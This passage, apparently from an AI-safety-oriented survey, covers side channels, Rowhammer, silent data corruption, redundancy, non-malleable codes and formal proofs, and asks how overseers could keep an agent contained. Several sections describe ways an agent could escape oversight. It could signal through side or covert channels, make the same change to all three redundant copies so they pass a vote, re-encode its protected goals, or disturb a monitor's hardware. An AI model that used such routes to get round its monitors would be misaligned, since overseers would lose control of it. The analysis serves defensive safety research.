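Sound can also leak a secret from a program that isn't trying to send anything. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2014), in *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis*, recovered 4,096-bit RSA keys within an hour from the noise that laptops made while decrypting messages the researchers had chosen. The attack worked with a phone next to the laptop or a more sensitive microphone several metres away. Radio and heat are among the channels that Parfait's proof leaves out.

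### Hardware-software contracts

Programmers can't avoid leaks unless they know what information a processor may leak. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) proposes a hardware-software contract that lists this information in terms of instructions, so programmers don't need to study the circuits.

Reineke illustrates the idea with a small processor on which a division takes 32 cycles, or 1 cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A suitable contract is that every division leaks its divisor. Let C(s) be the sequence of items that the contract lists as leaked when the program starts in state s. Two separate proofs are then needed:

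- The program is secure under the contract if C(s) = C(s′) whenever s and s′ differ only in secret data.
- The processor satisfies the contract if O(s) = O(s′) whenever C(s) = C(s′) and its caches and predictors start out the same.

Together, the tests imply non-interference on the real design. A program that always divides by 7 passes the first test whatever number it divides, but a program that divides by a secret fails. A contract under which divisions leak only the number being divided would be false for this processor. If the divisor were 0 in one run and 42 in another, an attacker would see the division finish after 1 cycle in the first run and 32 in the second, although the two runs are identical under the contract.

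For years, cryptographers assumed that code was safe if it didn't branch on secrets, use them to choose memory addresses, or pass them to instructions with variable timing. Spectre showed that modern processors violated this informal contract, because speculative execution could leak data that the program itself never used.

Proofs that a processor satisfies its contract exist only for fairly simple open-source designs. Commercial designs are closed, and Reineke thinks they are probably too complex for even their makers to verify with current methods. Intel and ARM now offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they handle, but these modes don't rule out leaks through speculative execution. Researchers can test a finished chip by running it on pairs of inputs that should look identical under the contract. Such tests have found previously unknown leaks in Intel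 and AMD processors, but they can't show that none remain.

More fundamentally, a contract covers only the observations it lists. Someone could add power use, and Reineke cites a team that proved a power contract for one small processor, but nobody can list an effect they haven't thought of. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives the example of seL4, a small operating system kernel with a proof of confidentiality. Spectre violated that confidentiality a few years later. The proof was correct, but the property it established was too narrow. Böhme argues that some of the properties a secure system needs stay unknown until an attack exposes them.

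One way around incomplete models is to measure the machine itself. In *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking*, Li, Crowley and colleagues (2025) run an attack repeatedly, often about 20 times, and calculate how confident a defender can be that its success rate is below some limit. The method treats the processor as a closed box, so it needs no simplified model. But it applies only to known attacks, and it assumes that the attacker doesn't change strategy partway through, which a learning agent might do.

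Contracts also depend on the processor executing the program correctly. They list the leaks that occur along the program's intended path, so a processor that departs from that path will almost certainly violate any useful contract. A bit flip or voltage fault can therefore undermine a proof about leakage even if it doesn't affect the secret itself.

### Agents without fixed inputs and outputs

A contract is meant to list all of a program's outputs. In a dualistic model of an agent, that list is complete by assumption. In AIXI, for example, the agent sends one action and receives one observation and one reward at each step, and the time it spends choosing isn't part of the action. Two agents that choose the same actions after different delays are therefore identical in the model, but a neighbouring program on a shared computer could tell them apart. An overseer with a perfect log of their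 official outputs could do so only if the log included precise times.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that embedded agents lack well-defined input and output channels because an environment much larger than the agent might contain copies of it, in which case the agent's decision also determines what happens wherever the copies are. Side channels are a more concrete reason for the same conclusion, since what counts as an output depends on who is nearby and what they can measure. Inputs are just as open-ended. A program with no network access could learn which website someone else was loading, and a search algorithm once evolved a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

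How much of this an agent can use depends on its access. Bostancı and colleagues assumed that both programs could run their own code, read a precise clock and clear data from the cache. An agent that only exchanges text with a fixed program can't do these things directly. A covert channel also needs a receiver that can recognize the signal, and in all the experiments above, people designed both the sender and the receiver. Two copies of the same agent might be able to work out a shared code without prior contact, but none of these experiments tested that.

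Overseers can close some channels without listing them. If an agent has a computer to itself, no other program can receive signals through shared caches or memory, even by methods researchers haven't discovered yet. Radio waves, sound and heat still get out, so overseers would need distance or shielding to keep them from reaching a receiver.

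## Error correction and redundancy against faults a program causes

A modern chip contains billions of transistors, and some of them will be defective or wear out. Computers still give correct answers nearly all the time, partly because engineers add redundancy, meaning extra parts, bits or runs that reveal an error or outvote it. The mathematics behind redundancy is usually based on the assumption that errors occur at random, which is doubtful when the running program influences which errors occur.

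### Von Neumann's threshold

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, John von Neumann asked how a machine could be more reliable than its parts. In his model, every component gives a wrong output with probability ε, independently of everything else.

Without correction, such errors accumulate. Suppose a component stores one bit by feeding it back to itself at every step. After s steps, the bit is still right with probability

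½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s

If ε is 0.001, the probability that the value is still correct after 1,000 steps is 57%, only slightly better than chance. Gács (1986) later argued more generally that stored information decays and has to be actively maintained.

Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of a circuit and pass their outputs to a component that takes the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η, the majority is wrong with probability

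η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the probability that at least two of the three copies are wrong. The other terms account for errors in the majority component itself. If a machine repeats this step many times and ε is below 1/6, the error rate settles at a stable level, such as about 10% when ε is 8%. If ε is 1/6 or above, the error rate drifts to one half, and the output no longer carries any information.

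The limit of 1/6 applies under favourable conditions. Von Neumann's proof for arbitrary circuits required ε to be below 0.0073, and its construction roughly tripled the number of components for every step of the calculation. A calculation with 160 steps would have needed about 2 × 10^76 times as many components. Another method used fewer components but replaced each wire with a bundle of about 20,000 wires, which was still impractical. Today's transistors are reliable enough that ordinary computers need neither method.

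All of this depends on the copies making errors independently. Without independence, von Neumann could guarantee only that η′ is at most ε + 3η, which is larger than η, so voting might make errors more likely.

The lectures call the assumption of constant, independent errors unrealistic and mention a weaker one, under which errors may depend on each other and on the machine's state, provided that no component's error probability exceeds ε in any state. Rowhammer violates even this weaker assumption, because enough activations of nearby rows put the memory into a state where a particular weak cell is very likely to flip.

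### Majority votes and common causes

Engineers still run three copies and take a majority vote, especially in safety-critical systems. If each copy fails independently with probability p and the voter is perfect, the system fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.001, this is about 0.000003, so the system is less than 1/300 as likely to fail as a single copy.

Now suppose that some common cause, such as a power failure or a bug in shared software, makes all three copies fail together with probability c. The system then fails with probability

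c + (1 − c)(3p² − 2p³)

which can't be less than c. If c is 0.0001, the total is about 0.000103, some 34 times as high as before. Adding copies hardly helps. With five copies, the independent part falls to about 0.00000001, but the total stays just above 0.0001.

For accidental faults, engineers can estimate c from experience and reduce it, for example by giving each copy its own power supply. For faults that a program causes, c depends on the program. Three copies of an agent that receive the same inputs will normally access memory in the same way, so if one copy disturbs its memory, the others probably will too.

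The vote may still reveal the problem if the copies fail differently. When all three answers disagree, the voter can't tell which is right, but it can raise an alarm. Random damage to a large program would often cause this kind of disagreement. But an agent that knew how to change itself in a particular way could make the same change to all three copies, and the changed version would then pass the vote.

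### What ECC assumes about bit flips

A common form of ECC adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. Like the ECC on Nvidia's cards, it corrects one flip in the resulting 72-bit word and detects two, but three or more can get past it. If each bit flips independently with probability p before the memory next checks the word, the probability of three or more flips is close to

(72 × 71 × 70 / 6) × p³ = 59,640 p³

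for small p, because there are 59,640 ways to choose three bits out of 72.

Suppose p is one in a million. A 64-gigabyte memory contains about 8.6 billion words. In each interval, an average of 22 words would have two flips, which ECC would detect, and 0.0005 would have three or more. An undetected error would therefore occur about once every 2,000 intervals.

This estimate does not apply to Rowhammer, because p differs between bits. If a word has three weak cells, and each flips half the time when a program hammers the rows nearby, all three flip together one time in eight, however low the average flip rate across the memory is. Such words are rare, but an attacker needs only one, and can search for it and return to it because the same cells tend to flip again. GPUThor found such a word on the A6000.

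ECC also can't detect a mistake that a processor makes during a calculation, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. If the processor then stores the wrong result, the memory adds valid check bits to it.

### Chips that miscalculate silently

Even accidental faults are less random than these formulas assume. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong result without signaling an error. Google's *Cores that don't count* (2021) traced such errors to manufacturing defects in processor cores and found them more often than software engineers expected, according to *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026). Meta's *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a processor that miscalculated powers of certain numbers. The machine's logs recorded no error, and engineers had to cut a test program from 430,000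 lines to 60 to isolate the fault.

More recently, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that the problem affects about one chip in a thousand in Google's data centres, with rates between 318 and 1,857 per million on 11 types of machine. Meta (2025) reports a similar rate, compared with about one fault per million devices for random bit flips from cosmic rays and similar events. Among AI accelerators that Google knew to be defective, the median chip produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking during training, or about one every 45 days.

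Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for months, so companies have to expect such errors. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Meta attributed six interruptions to them in 54 days of training Llama 3. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the training system repeated about 0.25% of steps because they looked suspicious, and that 6% of these repeats, or about one in 6,700 of all training steps, confirmed a hardware error.

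Ma and colleagues also trained models on 15 faulty machines and compared them with identical runs on healthy ones. During the main phase of training, the loss, which measures prediction errors, stayed similar, but the weights drifted apart. A faulty chip can thus change the resulting model without an obvious warning.

Whether these chips fail depends heavily on what they are running. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. Some failed only in particular operations, and one made certain errors only when the input numbers fell within specific ranges. Synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs, so ByteDance now looks for them by replaying the training run that went wrong, with the same data. Adding detailed monitoring code to two of the GPUs made them fail less often. The number of errors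 that ECC recorded did not correlate with the number of silent errors.

The errors also tend to affect several bits at once. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU. About half the corrupted values became zero. Fewer than 40% of the cases with flipped bits involved a single bit. The wrong values appeared at regular intervals in memory, probably because groups of threads share the same circuits.

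These workloads helped determine whether errors occurred and what form they took, even though nobody designed them to cause errors. Redundancy can still work under these conditions, but engineers have to measure how errors are correlated instead of multiplying small probabilities as if errors were independent.

### Checks against chosen errors

Software can check some calculations without repeating them. Neural networks spend much of their time multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. A method from 1984 uses the fact that

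eᵀ(WX) = (eᵀW)X

where W and X are the matrices and e is a column of ones. The left side adds up each column of the finished product. The right side adds up the columns of W first and then multiplies by X, which is much less work than computing the whole product again. If the two sides differ by more than rounding can explain, something went wrong.

An accidental error usually changes one of the sums. But if one entry in a column is too high by 5 and another is too low by 5, the sum is still correct. Accidental errors seldom cancel exactly, but someone who can choose the errors can make them cancel every time.

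A proof that a program tolerates faults needs a fault model, a formal statement of which faults can occur. *Verifying Programs Under Custom Application-Specific Execution Models* (Boston, Gong and Carbin, 2018) presents Leto, a tool that checks a program against a fault model the programmer writes. One of the paper's models allows at most one fault per run, a common assumption for cosmic rays. Another represents Rowhammer and allows any number of faulty writes to memory the programmer has marked as unreliable. But in the paper's example, a faulty write always stores a number that is too large by more than a set amount. Flipping a 1 to a 0 makes such a number smaller, so a proof based on that example would not cover flips in that direction.

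### Non-malleable codes

Cryptographers have developed codes to protect data from attackers who choose which changes to make. Some of these codes add random bits to the data before encoding it. *Non-Malleable Coding Against Bit-wise and Split-State Tampering* (2013) describes a type that very probably detects any pattern of bit flips, however many bits it changes, provided the attacker chooses the pattern without seeing the encoded data. Rowhammer doesn't fit this condition well, because its flips depend partly on the data and can reveal it, as in RAMBleed.

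When an attacker can overwrite data completely, no code can guarantee that the tampering will be detected, because the attacker can replace the data with a valid encoding of something else. In 2010, Dziembowski, Pietrzak and Wichs proposed a weaker goal, called non-malleability. *Quantum secure non-malleable codes in the split-state model* (2022) explains that with a non-malleable code, tampered data decodes either to the original message or to one unrelated to it. If the message is a spending limit, an attacker might destroy it or replace it with an arbitrary number, but couldn't reliably double it without knowing what it was.

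No code can guarantee even this against every attacker, because one who can decode the message, double it and encode the result will always succeed. Each code therefore works only against a particular family of tampering functions, the rules by which an attacker may turn stored bits into new ones. The original work showed that a suitable code exists for any family of at most 2^(2^(αn)) functions, where n is the length of the encoded data and α is a constant below 1. There are 2^(n × 2^n) functions in total, so even the largest of these families leaves out nearly all of them.

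Two families are especially well studied. In bitwise tampering, the attacker may keep, flip or overwrite each bit, but what happens to one bit can't depend on the others. In split-state tampering, the encoded data has two parts, L and R, and the attacker turns them into

f(L) and g(R)

Here f and g can be any functions, but neither can use information from the other part. *Split-State Non-Malleable Codes and Secret Sharing Schemes for Quantum Messages* (2023) justifies this model with a scenario in which the parts are on physically isolated servers.

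Researchers have since relaxed these limits. *Non-Malleable Extractors and Codes for Composition of Tampering, Interleaved Tampering and More* (2018) considers attackers who choose how to divide the data or pass a limited amount of information between the parts. *Rate 1/5 Non-Malleable Codes against Entangled Split-State Tampering* (2026) allows the two tamperers to share entangled quantum states, which can correlate their actions more strongly than any plan agreed in advance could. A rate of 1/5 means the encoded data is about five times as long as the message, so encoding the weights of a large model would take a lot of extra storage.

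These codes could protect an agent's stored goals or weights from outside interference. They offer much less protection from the agent itself if it has permission to update that data, because updating requires access to the programs that decode and encode it. The agent can use them to decode the data, change it and encode the new version, which no code prevents. The weights are also unprotected while the agent is using them, since a processor has to decode them first.

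### Tamper-resilient circuits

A tamper-resilient circuit is meant to protect data during computation as well as in storage. *Private Circuits II* (Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2006) describes a well-known design for resisting an attacker who can change a limited number of wires anywhere in the circuit in each clock cycle. The circuit encodes its values redundantly, so serious tampering produces an invalid value, which spreads and erases the circuit's memory. The attacker learns essentially nothing beyond what ordinary use of the circuit would reveal.

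The design protects secrets but doesn't keep the program running, so an agent could still destroy a monitor on such a circuit by tampering with the circuit. The limit on how many wires an agent can tamper with is also a strong assumption, because a drop in voltage can affect a large part of a chip at once.

### Separate machines and different machines

Repeating a calculation on the same circuit catches temporary errors but can miss a permanent defect, which may give the same wrong answer twice. Google's Ironwood AI chips repeat a random sample of operations on a different part of the chip. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), this found defective units that every other screening method had missed, without slowing the chips down. Meta describes a more resource-intensive approach that repeats training steps on separate machines at random times. If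 the results differ, training pauses briefly, engineers remove only the machines involved for investigation, and training resumes with replacements.

Physical separation also limits what one program can disturb. Two users' circuits share power wiring if they are on the same FPGA, which separate boards with separate supplies avoid. Within a memory chip, unused guard rows can partly separate different programs' data, and researchers can prove that these rows are sufficient if they know the blast radius, which is how many rows away a disturbance can reach.

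Running two copies of an agent on separate machines is useful even if the copies behave identically. Weak cells are in different places on different memory modules, so the same accesses would probably flip different bits, and comparing the copies could reveal the damage. Separation helps less against a weakness in the chip's design, because every chip of that model has it.

Using different kinds of chips, or programs written by separate teams, reduces the number of shared weaknesses, but it makes the results harder to compare. Computers round numbers during long calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer slightly. Zheng and colleagues found that changing only the network connections between GPUs altered the training loss, and that moving a training run to a smaller group of GPUs altered the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

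If the machines are identical, engineers can fix the order of every operation, as ByteDance does, so that any difference between their results indicates an error. If the machines are different, the comparison has to allow some tolerance, so it can miss small errors. One of ByteDance's defective GPUs produced average errors below 0.001 in a test of matrix multiplication.

Some component has to compare the results from redundant machines. Von Neumann noted that a system can't be more reliable than the last component that produces its output. If an agent can disturb the memory or power supply of the machine that does the comparing, extra copies elsewhere offer little protection, so that machine most needs separate hardware.

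## Proving programs correct on hardware they can disturb

Redundancy makes undetected faults rarer, but how much rarer depends on how the faults are correlated. A proof could avoid that question by showing that a program cannot affect critical memory, but most proofs about software assume that the hardware executes the program correctly.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4 is a microkernel, the minimal core of an operating system. Its developers proved that its C code matches a specification, and for some processors they extended the proof to the machine code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions:

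- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines of hand-written ARM code, or a similar amount for other processors, are correct.
- **Hardware.** The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
- **Hardware management.** The code that manages caches and stored address translations is correct and has no other effect on the kernel.
- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines of code load the kernel correctly and put it into a consistent starting state.
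- **Virtual memory.** Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs. The developers proved conditions meant to ensure this, but the proof checker can't tell whether they thought of every condition.
- **Direct memory access (DMA).** No device other than the processor and its memory management unit accesses memory directly, or any device that does so behaves properly.
- **Side channels.** The hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. Only the confidentiality proof needs this assumption, and the developers know it to be false.

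Rowhammer and Plundervolt, described earlier, violate the second of these assumptions. The earlier attacks that let a GPU write to the host's main memory violate the sixth. seL4's developers require verified drivers for devices with direct memory access, but a verified driver might not have stopped the GPU attacks, because the flipped bits were in the GPU's own memory.

According to seL4's documentation, the proof's predictions don't apply if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes memory, and people will always have to check some assumptions about the physical world by other means. The developers advise anyone who doubts the proof to worry about the assumptions first, because they are much more likely than the proof to cause problems.

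A program running on seL4 could use Rowhammer to make the proof's hardware assumption false. The kernel is supposed to keep programs apart whatever they do, but on vulnerable memory that guarantee holds only if no program hammers the memory.

### A hypervisor verified without caches

A proof can also fail on hardware that has no fault. *Secure System Virtualization* (Nemati, 2017) describes a small hypervisor for ARM processors that runs Linux alongside other software and keeps their memory separate. The researchers first proved this isolation for a simplified model of the system, then showed that the hypervisor's machine code preserved it. They also used the hypervisor to protect a monitor that prevents attackers from injecting code into Linux. Linux must not be able to access the monitor, so the monitor depends on the isolation.

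The model had no caches, so each memory address had exactly one value at any time. On a real processor, a cache can contain one value for an address while main memory contains another. Nemati and colleagues exploited cache effects to get past the isolation. The attack invalidated the hypervisor's proof and any other proof that relied on a model without caches.

The researchers then developed countermeasures and repaired the proof. Besides adding caches to the model, they had to extend the hypervisor's security properties to cover the data caches, because those properties had referred only to memory. The work covers only single-core processors, since several cores sharing memory would have made the analysis much more complicated.

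The gap was discovered only through an attack, as with Spectre and seL4's confidentiality proof. seL4's list of assumptions at least includes cache management, so a cautious user knows where to look. Hardware-software contracts serve a similar purpose for leaks.

### A model in which reading can change memory

*Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, a 2026 draft by Berger and Naseredini, replaces the integrity assumption with a rule that allows for Rowhammer. They wrote all their definitions and proofs in Lean, a language whose proof checker verifies every step.

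Their programs use a very small language. It has variables that contain whole numbers, addition, comparisons, "if" and "while". In the ordinary version, memory supports two operations:

read: (location, memory) → value

write: (location, value, memory) → memory

In the Rowhammer version, they become:

read: (location, memory) → Dist(value, memory)

write: (location, value, memory) → Dist(memory)

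Dist stands for a probability distribution over possible results. A read now produces a new memory as well as a value, since the access may flip bits elsewhere. The program receives the stored value before any fault occurs, so the fault affects only later reads. A write likewise stores its value before any fault. The rest of the language stays the same.

Each location has a victim set, the other locations that an access to it might disturb. The model doesn't represent voltages or capacitors. Instead, it has four conditions:

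- **F1.** Faults occur only when the program reads or writes memory. Adding two numbers or choosing a branch never causes one.
- **F2.** A fault changes nothing outside the victim set of the location the program accessed. Inside the set, any change can happen with any probability, and changes may depend on one another.
- **F3.** The probabilities depend only on the victim set and the current contents of memory. Earlier accesses, the time and any hidden state of the chip make no difference.
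- **F4.** The same probabilities apply throughout the run.

Only F2 has to be assumed separately about faults. The other three follow from how Berger and Naseredini set up the model.

### Example programs that go wrong

In the first of Berger and Naseredini's examples, a program stores 1 in x and then increases y forever:

x := 1; while (0 = 0) do y := y + 1

The program never writes to x again, so normally x stays at 1. But suppose x and y are in adjacent rows of memory. Each pass through the loop accesses y twice, once to read it and once to write it. If each access damages x with probability p and no later fault repairs it, x is still 1 after n passes with probability

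(1 − p)^(2n)

If p is one in a million, this falls to about 14% after a million passes. A programmer who checked only which instructions write to x would miss the problem.

The second example shows that a fault can also change which instructions run:

x := y; x := x; if x = y then skip else P

Here "skip" means "do nothing", and P is any other piece of code. The program copies y into x, so the two should be equal and P should never run. But accessing x may flip a bit in y after the copy. The comparison then fails and the computer runs P.

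The third involves a location that nobody thought to protect:

z := z + 1; if x = 0 then skip else P

Suppose x starts at 0 and is the only protected location, so no other protected location is near it. But the program also uses z, which is next to x, and accessing z can damage x and cause P to run.

Faults can even affect whether a program stops. Another example repeats "y := z + 1; x := x − 1" for as long as x is greater than 17. Normally x decreases by 1 on each pass, so the program stops. Suppose writing to y adds 2 to x with probability p. On each pass, x then rises by 1 with probability p and falls by 1 otherwise. The program may run forever only if p is above ½. Otherwise, it stops with probability 1, by a standard result about random walks. If p is 0.6 and x starts at 18, it stops with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Berger and Naseredini state that the program may run forever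 for any p between 0 and 1, but this mistake doesn't affect their theorem, which rules out this kind of interference altogether.

### The separation theorem

The theorem has three premises:

1. Faults obey F1 to F4.
2. Every protected location is outside the victim set of every protected location.
3. The program reads and writes only protected locations.

Under these premises, for any starting memory and any number of steps n,

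view(run with faults, n) = view(run without faults, n) with probability 1

where the view consists of the protected memory, the part of the program still to run, and the sequence of reads and writes so far. In other words, the program does exactly what it would do on perfect hardware. It also stops after the same number of steps, or runs forever if it would have done so anyway. The first two examples violate the second premise, because x and y are next to each other. The third violates the third premise, because z isn't protected.

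The proof goes one step at a time. If the two runs have reached the same point in the program with identical protected memory, they execute the same next instruction. If that instruction accesses memory, it accesses a protected location, so any fault can affect only that location's victim set, which contains no protected location. The protected memory is therefore still identical in both runs after the step, and the same argument applies to the next step.

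This argument does not depend on how likely faults are or whether they are independent, which is a major advantage over von Neumann's majority votes and the usual calculations for ECC. To test the extreme case, Berger and Naseredini defined a fault that corrupts every location in the victim set on every access, and the theorem still holds. They also proved that the premises can all be true together in such a case, which rules out the problem that Lööw and colleagues found in their compiler theorem.

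Dullien's proof covers only the password server, and it holds when an attacker flips no more than one bit of the data the program depends on. The separation theorem applies to any program and any number of flips, provided they occur only in places the program never uses.

"Any program" includes one that an adversary wrote to cause as many bit flips as possible. If the premises hold for an agent, its overseers don't have to know whether it could discover Rowhammer or would want to use it. The effect may exist on that machine, but the agent can't use it to change its protected memory or how its program runs.

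As a consequence of the theorem, Berger and Naseredini prove that a program satisfying its premises leaks information under Rowhammer only if it would also leak without Rowhammer. A program that copies a secret into a public variable is insecure in either case. Secret variables need protection as well as public ones, because a bit flip in a secret could change which branch the program takes and therefore what it later makes public.

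However, the observers in this result see only protected memory, the sequence of accesses and whether the program has finished. An attacker using RAMBleed looks for bit flips in their own memory, which would be outside the protected set. F2 limits which locations a fault can change, but not which data can influence the fault, so the theorem doesn't rule out that kind of leak.

### Guard rows

Engineers can satisfy the second premise by leaving unused guard rows between the rows they want to protect. This form of physical separation predates the theorem.

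*CAn't Touch This* (Brasser, Davi and colleagues, 2016) presented two software defences for existing computers. The first searches for vulnerable memory in advance and tells the operating system not to use it. The researchers developed the second because nobody knew whether the set of vulnerable cells changes over time or with conditions such as temperature. The second defence lets bits flip but leaves at least one empty row between the kernel's memory and that of ordinary programs, so a program can damage only memory it could already change. Both stopped the attacks they were tested against, with almost no loss of speed.

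One empty row is enough only if disturbance never reaches further than the next row. Brasser and colleagues knew of an earlier report that disturbance could reach further. They hadn't seen this in their experiments, but they designed the system to support wider gaps. Half-Double later demonstrated an attack across two rows.

A gap between the kernel and other programs costs very little memory, but it doesn't stop a program from disturbing itself. The theorem requires every protected row to be separated from every other. If the blast radius is b rows, this takes b guard rows for each row of data, and the share of memory left for data is

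1 / (b + 1)

Data can fill half of the memory if b is 1 and a third if b is 2. With b at 2, a 64-gigabyte memory would have room for about 21 gigabytes of data. ZebRAM, a 2018 defence that Berger and Naseredini also discuss, puts guard rows between all rows of data.

The layout with a single gap can keep an overseen agent from damaging a monitor's memory. Guaranteeing that the agent can't corrupt its own policy by hammering requires the layout that uses more memory, which would be a considerable burden for a model whose weights already fill most of the available memory.

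### What has to be true of the memory chip

F3 is the condition that fits real memory worst. Real disturbance builds up between refreshes, but in the model the first access is as likely to cause a flip as the ten-thousandth, given the same memory contents. Berger and Naseredini consider the model more pessimistic than real memory because it allows arbitrary damage after a single access. They expect the proof to work for faults that depend on history too. This seems likely, since the argument depends only on the limit on where faults can occur, but they haven't yet proved it.

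F1 excludes faults caused by anything other than the program's memory accesses, such as cosmic rays, low voltage or heat. It also makes the victim set harder to determine, because a correct set must include any rows that TRR's own refreshes disturb.

The model also keeps the program separate from memory, so a fault can change a variable but not an instruction. On a real computer, variables and instructions are usually both in DRAM, and Chen and colleagues showed how much damage a flip in a neural network's instructions can do. The protected set would therefore have to include the program's code and its page tables. Checking the third premise would also be harder, because real programs calculate addresses while they run, whereas the text of a program in the small language shows which locations it uses.

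The most important physical premise is the blast radius. Manufacturers don't publish the layout of their chips, and a chip may store data in a different row from the one its address suggests, so Berger and Naseredini leave experimenters to measure the layout and the radius for each device. A flip three rows away would show that a radius of two is wrong, but finding no such flip doesn't prove that two is right. If the true radius is larger than the assumed one, the theorem doesn't apply to that chip.

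### Proofs as a limit on superintelligence

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) hope to use proof far more broadly. They argue that people could control even a superintelligent AI by requiring proofs at every point where it might cause serious harm, because it couldn't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Powerful hardware would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet a formal specification. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, because a simple trusted program would check the proof. One existing proof checker is only about 300 lines long.

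Much of this work depends on computers finding proofs that would take people too long to write, which has become more practical. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that AI agents and Lean now make it practical for people to check only the short statement of what a proof establishes and leave the long proof to a formal system, and it recommends that they do so. For example, a reader can understand the separation theorem's three premises without following the Lean code. Finding out whether those premises are true of a particular memory module still takes experiments.

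Tegmark and Omohundro recognize that the hardware needs guarantees too. Their list of unsolved problems includes limiting the errors that arise from treating a physical device as a computation, and proving that a device's sensors would detect every physically possible attack in time for it to erase its secret keys. They concede that an adversary with enough energy could probably destroy any device, and that attackers might trigger the erasure just to disable it. The existing secure hardware technologies they mention include Intel's SGX, which Plundervolt had broken three years earlier.

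They also argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI might find. This is a reason to want a proof, but a proof applies to the real machine only if the axioms describe that machine correctly. Nemati's hypervisor had a proof of isolation but could still be attacked, because the axioms described a machine without caches.

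In 2024, Omohundro discussed Rowhammer in the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, a post he wrote with Ben Goldhaber that proposes formal specifications for physical systems in general. He called existing defences "fairly hacky" and said a full solution would probably need a formal model of the memory chip's electromagnetic and material physics. Such a model might make it possible to identify every dangerous access pattern and translate programs into equivalent ones that provably never produce those patterns.

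This approach could avoid leaving half or more of the memory empty, but it requires much more knowledge of the chip. Berger and Naseredini need to know only how far a disturbance can reach, while Omohundro would also need to know which sequences of accesses cause one, and the designers of TRR repeatedly got that wrong. Omohundro acknowledged that an adversary might also influence physics at a deeper level than the model describes. For instance, an engineer's model of a steel beam may no longer apply if someone has tampered with the beam's manufacture. Omohundro concluded that formal models should include possible weaknesses in their own assumptions.

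### Can anyone show that the model is complete?

Critics doubt that such proofs can be extended to the physical world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the relevant sciences have no complete set of rules to put into such a system. For example, engineers verified that the landing software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, was free of certain internal errors, but they had no proof that a defective transistor wouldn't make the software fail, or that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

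Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a real machine matches the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and inspecting every transistor and wire may be impossible in practice. Guarantees about physical systems would therefore need intensive and continuous inspection. The same difficulty arises with guard rows, because two memory modules with the same label may arrange their rows differently.

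Some of Dickson's examples pose harder problems than the advocates need to solve. In one, proving that a DNA synthesis machine is safe requires simulating an entire human body. A commenter objected that the actual proposal was narrower, for example to prove that the machine can't make certain known pathogens. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach Dickson criticizes doesn't promise a failure rate of zero and that a safety specification can include probabilities.

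*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Tegmark, Omohundro and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three parts: a world model that describes the effects of an AI's outputs, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the outputs against both. Ammann, a co-author, defended the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model but argues that the model can be useful without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is less informative than one that predicts 37.2, but it is more likely to be right, and it may be enough to prove that nothing overheats. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that can happen and possibly more.

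Berger and Naseredini allow for any damage within the victim set instead of trying to predict which bits will flip. Their model is sound only if that set is large enough to cover the faults that occur on real hardware, so underestimating the blast radius would make it unsound.

An overapproximation can also be too cautious to be useful. Omohundro gave a simple example in the discussion of Rowhammer and related problems. Suppose a program calculates x − x, and x is known only to be between 0 and 1. A crude method treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated and gives a range of −1 to 1, which is correct, but the result is always 0. Better methods account for both occurrences having the same value, though a critic replied that doing this for a large neural network would quickly require too much computation. Omohundro proposed leaving the network unverified and requiring it to produce a simpler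 program, with a proof, for any dangerous task. The critic thought that AI systems restricted in this way would be far less useful than their competitors.

A commenter on Ammann's post dismissed the idea that sound approximations could be precise enough to be useful, and nobody has yet shown that they can be for complex environments. Guard rows are a much easier case, because when data is moved further apart, a proof can ignore most of the physics and still give an exact result about the program.

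As a second line of defence, Ammann suggests a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicts and switches to a simpler backup system if they differ. The same commenter supported monitoring but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Monitoring makes more sense when the guarantee depends on physical premises, since the monitor might detect that one of them has failed. The monitor would need memory and power that the agent can't disturb, and it could miss a bit flip that doesn't affect anything it observes.

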